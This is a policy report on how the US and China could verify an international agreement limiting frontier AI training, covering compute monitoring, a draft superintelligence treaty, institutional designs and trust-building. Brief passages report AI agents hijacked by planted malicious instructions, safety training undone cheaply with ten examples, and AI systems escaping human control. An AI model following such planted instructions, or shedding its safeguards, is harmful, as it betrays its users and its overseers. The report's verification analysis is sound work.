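The 2026 experiments are a start, but the most accurate ones used a single chip, and the test of a meter for a whole building was a simulation. Cankaya's system is still a working draft. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also describes the available methods as varying in maturity and calls for more testing.

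Scher and Thiergart argue that until better tools exist, physical access can often substitute for them. If a chip's location can't be verified remotely, inspectors can go and look at it. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can limit its outside connections, leaving enough capacity to send text to users but too little to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The disadvantage is that foreign inspectors would have access to some of the host's most sensitive buildings.

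Checking that a data centre is switched off is much easier than checking what it is doing when it is on, because a meter reading close to zero needs little interpretation. In the research survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better instruments would allow governments to turn some data centres back on.

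## Whether the United States and China would accept a shared AI monitor

Inspectors with better instruments could learn much more about what a data centre is doing, but governments would still have to agree on who receives the readings, who interprets them and who can block an inspection.

Existing bodies and proposals offer four designs. An agency could issue findings, as the IAEA does. A hub could send every member the same data and leave each to draw its own conclusions, as the CTBTO does. A joint technical body could collect data for the United States and China, which would also each run their own checks. A panel of scientists could report on the general risks of AI without judging whether any state has kept an agreement.

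The designs cope differently with the problems that monitors of nuclear and chemical weapons have run into:

| Problem | Agency with findings | Data hub | Joint body plus national checks | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed readings | A vote produces one official text, which the loser can reject | Each government draws its own conclusion | The two powers may draw opposite conclusions from the same data | It judges no state, so there is little to dispute |
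| Vetoes | None, if a majority decides | None, since nobody votes | Either power can block special inspections | None, but governments can ignore it |
| Withheld data | A refusal can itself count as a breach | Everyone sees the gap, but nobody rules on it | Chips stay off until inspectors can check them | It depends on what companies publish |
| Source protection | It can keep a tip secret, at some cost in credibility | It suits instruments better than spies | Poor for intelligence about either power | It rarely needs secret sources |
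| Slow reporting | Weeks to years | Hours or days | Hours for data, days for explanations | About a year |

The panel avoids most of the problems because it attempts so little. It could warn governments that models were getting better at designing weapons, but it couldn't find out whether a rival had secretly trained such a model.

An AI agency's most important findings would be about the United States and China. Other members could outvote either country, but few could bear the consequences of punishing it. The IAEA mostly avoids this difficulty because it applies its strictest inspections to states without nuclear weapons.

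The United States and China would have to concede less to accept a hub, because it doesn't judge them. But they would still argue over ambiguous readings, such as the size of a training run, unless the agreement had fixed the definitions and figures in advance.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The joint design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a possible treaty article by article. Its rules depend on the size of a training run:

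| Total operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ (or 10²³ for further training of an existing model) | Banned |

Operators would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored building. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit, above which approval is required, and five years to reach the upper limit, above which the ban applies. A company could therefore avoid the approval rule with a few unmonitored chips, but it would struggle to break the ban.

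A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, watch data centres and repeat some of the declared work to check that operators had described it truthfully. An Executive Council would oversee the body. The Council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Either country could also veto the technical body's decisions.

The technical body would have to give both powers everything it received or produced, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each power would combine this with its own intelligence and reach its own conclusion. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect both powers to insist on checks based on their own analysis. The data would be a public signal between the two powers, but the draft does not guarantee other members the same access, so they would have to take more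 on trust.

The draft deals well with withheld data. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A government that interrupted the data would therefore lose the use of its chips, whereas Russia faced no comparable penalty when its radionuclide stations stopped sending data in 2019.

The arrangement is worse at protecting sources. Suppose an American spy discovers a hidden data centre in China. If the United States gives the report to the technical body, the body has to give it to China, so the United States would probably keep the report to itself. The same rule could expose a Chinese engineer who contacted the body directly. Another clause lets the body reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and the draft doesn't explain which rule takes priority. The arrangement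 should work better for intelligence about third countries, which the two powers have more reason to share.

The veto is probably a bigger weakness. Inspectors could visit a suspicious undeclared site only if the whole Council agreed, so the United States and China could each block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would let either power force an inspection of the other, up to the draft's limit of 20 a year in any one country.

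An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is quick for diplomats, but in five days 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example could do about 17 times as much computing as the draft allows in any single training run. The complaints procedure would be too slow to catch a large run, so inspectors would have to catch it through continuous monitoring.

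As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or even bomb the data centres involved without the Council's permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could veto any criticism. The target would have promised not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise. So at the most dangerous moment, the United States and China would again each act on their own interpretation of the evidence, though with far more shared data than they have now.

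Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages.

### What exists in late 2026

States have not agreed to limit AI training, so no international body checks compliance with such a limit. Several bodies do produce evidence about AI that governments can share.

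The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and how it could go wrong. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the report's finding that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks, their own rules for handling dangerous models, more than doubled during 2025. The report has no inspectors to check whether companies follow the frameworks they publish.

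The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and produce a yearly summary report covering only non-military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Chatham House, a think tank in London, warns that UN negotiations on AI may produce only what every member can accept.

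National AI institutes gather their own evidence by testing models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union in the institutes' international network, including the United States and Britain but not China. The institutes can report how a model performed on their tests only if they have access to it. According to Chatham House, public agencies mostly rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

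Independent evaluators working inside a company could see much more, including internal records and unreleased models. They could confirm that the company had followed its own safety rules. But they need the company's consent, and they can't vouch for its competitors. American evaluators are also unlikely to reassure Beijing about an American company unless Chinese experts can check some of their work.

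American and Chinese testers have already given different impressions of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab reported that none of the leading models it tested, including DeepSeek's, had crossed its "red lines" for extreme risks. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them.

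These results are compatible, because the Shanghai researchers tested whether models had reached certain dangerous levels of ability, while the Americans measured how easily an attacker could hijack them. But a government could quote whichever result suited it as evidence that DeepSeek's models were safe or unsafe.

Even identical tests can produce different scores. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a large pool of questions, and two institutes each ask it 200 questions chosen at random. Their scores will differ by at least 4 percentage points about one time in five. An agreement that depended on test scores would have to specify how many questions to ask, how to ask them and how large a difference to ignore.

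### What the two governments say

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, President Trump and President Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The two governments announced this agreement in slightly different words, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI". The difference is probably harmless, but it could lead to a dispute if one government took "SI incidents" to mean only those involving the most powerful models.

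The United States and China haven't publicly defined what counts as an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would justify using their channel or what each side would have to report. This was still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. It cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

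The channel also relies on each government to report its own incidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious Chinese incident in a given year, and only a 30% chance that China would report it. After a year without a report, the United States should still put the chance that one had occurred at 41%. A monitoring body with its own instruments could detect incidents that China didn't report, which would make a year without reports more reassuring.

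*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the next talks to cover testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary listed no such topics, according to EconoTimes. Bessent planned to exchange testing practices, a much smaller step than letting Chinese experts test an American model. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

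American officials have also been hostile to international control in general. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

China is much more positive about international institutions than the United States is. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). The day before, Guo was asked about calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for AI companies to slow down. One of them, Dario Amodei, had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security.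 Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

In these statements, neither government offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres or ruled it out. China's support for the UN doesn't show whether it would admit them, because a UN body could publish reports for years without inspecting anything.

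Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for both countries at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty, because it can regulate them at home. It also says China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that training produces) or training processes.

Both claims are a little too strong. The United States can regulate its own companies, but only an agreement would give it a say over China's. Some leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, so inspectors would learn no secrets from those weights. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for unreleased models, military work and training methods. The 2025 draft would face this obstacle because it requires developers to show the technical body their training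 code and data for any run above 10²² operations.

For now, the two governments seem likely to accept an incident channel and some exchange of testing methods. They might later accept a hub that collected chip counts or power readings, which would reveal less than access to models would. Their current statements give little reason to expect either to accept an agency that could rule that it had broken an agreement.

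### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Brundage thinks an AI agency would need credibility as well as access to the largest data centres and the supply chains behind them. Credibility would take expert staff from many countries and a reputation for sticking to the facts.

Access might be easier to arrange than it was for nuclear technology. Brundage points out that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML. Belfield similarly notes that each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

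Governments also share some interests, since hardly any want terrorists to get help with biological weapons or an AI system to escape human control. Brundage thinks they could agree on minimum safety and security standards and then check that everyone with large amounts of compute meets them. Developers could then compete without suspecting their rivals of abandoning the most basic precautions.

An agency could be useful before states trusted it to inspect anything. Wasil notes that the IAEA's emergency centre spreads information after a nuclear accident and helps countries ask for assistance. An AI version could receive incident reports from many countries, which might make the new channel between Washington and Beijing useful to other countries.

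Belfield would build the agency gradually out of the national institutes. They would start by testing models and developing common safeguards, then begin to monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. To encourage states to join, Belfield would allow only those whose rules the agency had approved to import the most advanced chips. That would be a strong incentive for most countries but not for the United States, which designs most of those chips. China might join to get better chips, or it might prefer to make its own rather than depend on an agency's approval.

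The first objection is that experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Wasil observes that countries needed a shared view of the nuclear threat before they could form the IAEA, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made that threat plain. Chatham House thinks a lasting system for AI may emerge only after a crisis. If so, it would help to have equipment and procedures ready, because governments might be willing to agree for only a few weeks.

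Monitoring large data centres would also miss some dangers. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can make changes like this on a small computer that inspectors wouldn't check. Gomes still favours an international body somewhat like the IAEA, with safeguards built into the chips. But an agency that counted large training runs could report full compliance while people misused modified models.

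AI might also change too fast for inspectors. A state breaking an agreement might need only hours or minutes for some dangerous steps, though Brundage stresses that nobody knows. Brundage suggests that AI systems could work as auditors and keep up. China would hardly trust an auditor trained by an American company, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Each side would probably have to supply its own auditor and compare the answers.

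### When two countries hold most of the chips

Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, China about 15%, and everyone else roughly 10%.

An agreement would be easier to negotiate because only two governments, the United States and China, are needed to cover most of the world's AI training, but this also makes it harder to monitor. When five states monitor a sixth, four can outvote one that misreads the evidence. But if only China can check the United States, the only outside assessment comes from a rival that would gain or lose from any punishment. Other governments would have no good way to tell whether to believe it.

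Third countries don't need as many chips as the powers they are checking, though. If inspectors reran a random 0.1% of all American and Chinese AI computations, they would need less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power. Britain, Japan or a group of smaller countries could afford that. They would have more trouble finding experts who didn't depend on American or Chinese companies, and getting permission to enter the data centers.

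Companies in some third countries already hold useful evidence. TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands have records of what they made and where they sent it.

But these countries may not want to accuse either power. Developing countries mostly depend on the United States or China for AI technology, and Chatham House reports that middle powers' worries about access have made them less keen on strict rules. A government that feared losing its supply of chips might keep quiet about a breach. Reporting one would be safer if many countries had the same data, because none would have to make the accusation alone.

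### Ways to earn trust

The United States and China could try to make a shared monitor more believable by building the equipment together, analysing the data twice, hiring staff from both countries and sharing the raw recordings.

China wouldn't trust a recording device that the United States had built alone, because it might leak secrets or hide American breaches. Engineers from both countries could design it together, as British and Norwegian scientists did with a device for checking nuclear warheads, but whoever manufactured it could still tamper with it. If the United States made 20 devices, China could pick 10 at random to take apart and install the rest. If the United States had tampered with two, there is a 76% chance that China would take apart at least one of them. China might still miss the tampering, because changes inside a chip are very hard to find. Simple devices with older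 chips would therefore be safer than advanced ones.

Duplicate analysis means giving the same recordings to an American team and a Chinese team. If each had to submit its conclusion before seeing the other's, neither could adjust its answer in response. Inspectors could also secretly arrange a few forbidden training runs and check whether both teams detected them. Each government would then have some evidence of how often the other's analysts missed a breach. These tests wouldn't stop a team from lying about a real breach, but the team would have to explain why it had detected the test runs and missed the real one.

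Mixed staffing could change how much a government trusts a finding. In the earlier example, one power considered the staff prejudiced, so their report raised its estimate of a breach only from 10% to 12.5%. Suppose that power is China, and one of its own inspectors has to sign the report too. If China thinks the inspector would sign 80% of correct accusations and only 5% of false ones, a signed report should raise its estimate to 70%.

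Having American and Chinese inspectors both sign reports would work best when the accused is a third country. If either the United States or China were accused, its own inspector might refuse to sign however good the evidence was. The body should therefore be able to publish a report without every signature and show who refused. The 2025 draft gives the two countries' inspectors a stronger role by letting either refuse to approve a medium-sized training run. This protects each country if the other's inspector is too lenient, but it also lets either country hold up the other's legitimate research.

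Sharing raw data has the best record of the four, because the CTBTO has done it for years and even rivals use its recordings. For AI, the two governments could start with data that reveal little, such as chip totals, power readings and codes that show whether anyone has altered a record. They would also need to share their methods of analysis, because they would gain less if only one side could interpret the readings.

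The easiest trial would not require access to either country's facilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Shanghai AI Lab could agree on one set of tests and run them separately on a model whose weights are already public. They could then publish both sets of scores on the same day and try to explain any differences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting similarly, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Chan also warns that distrust could limit even these exchanges.
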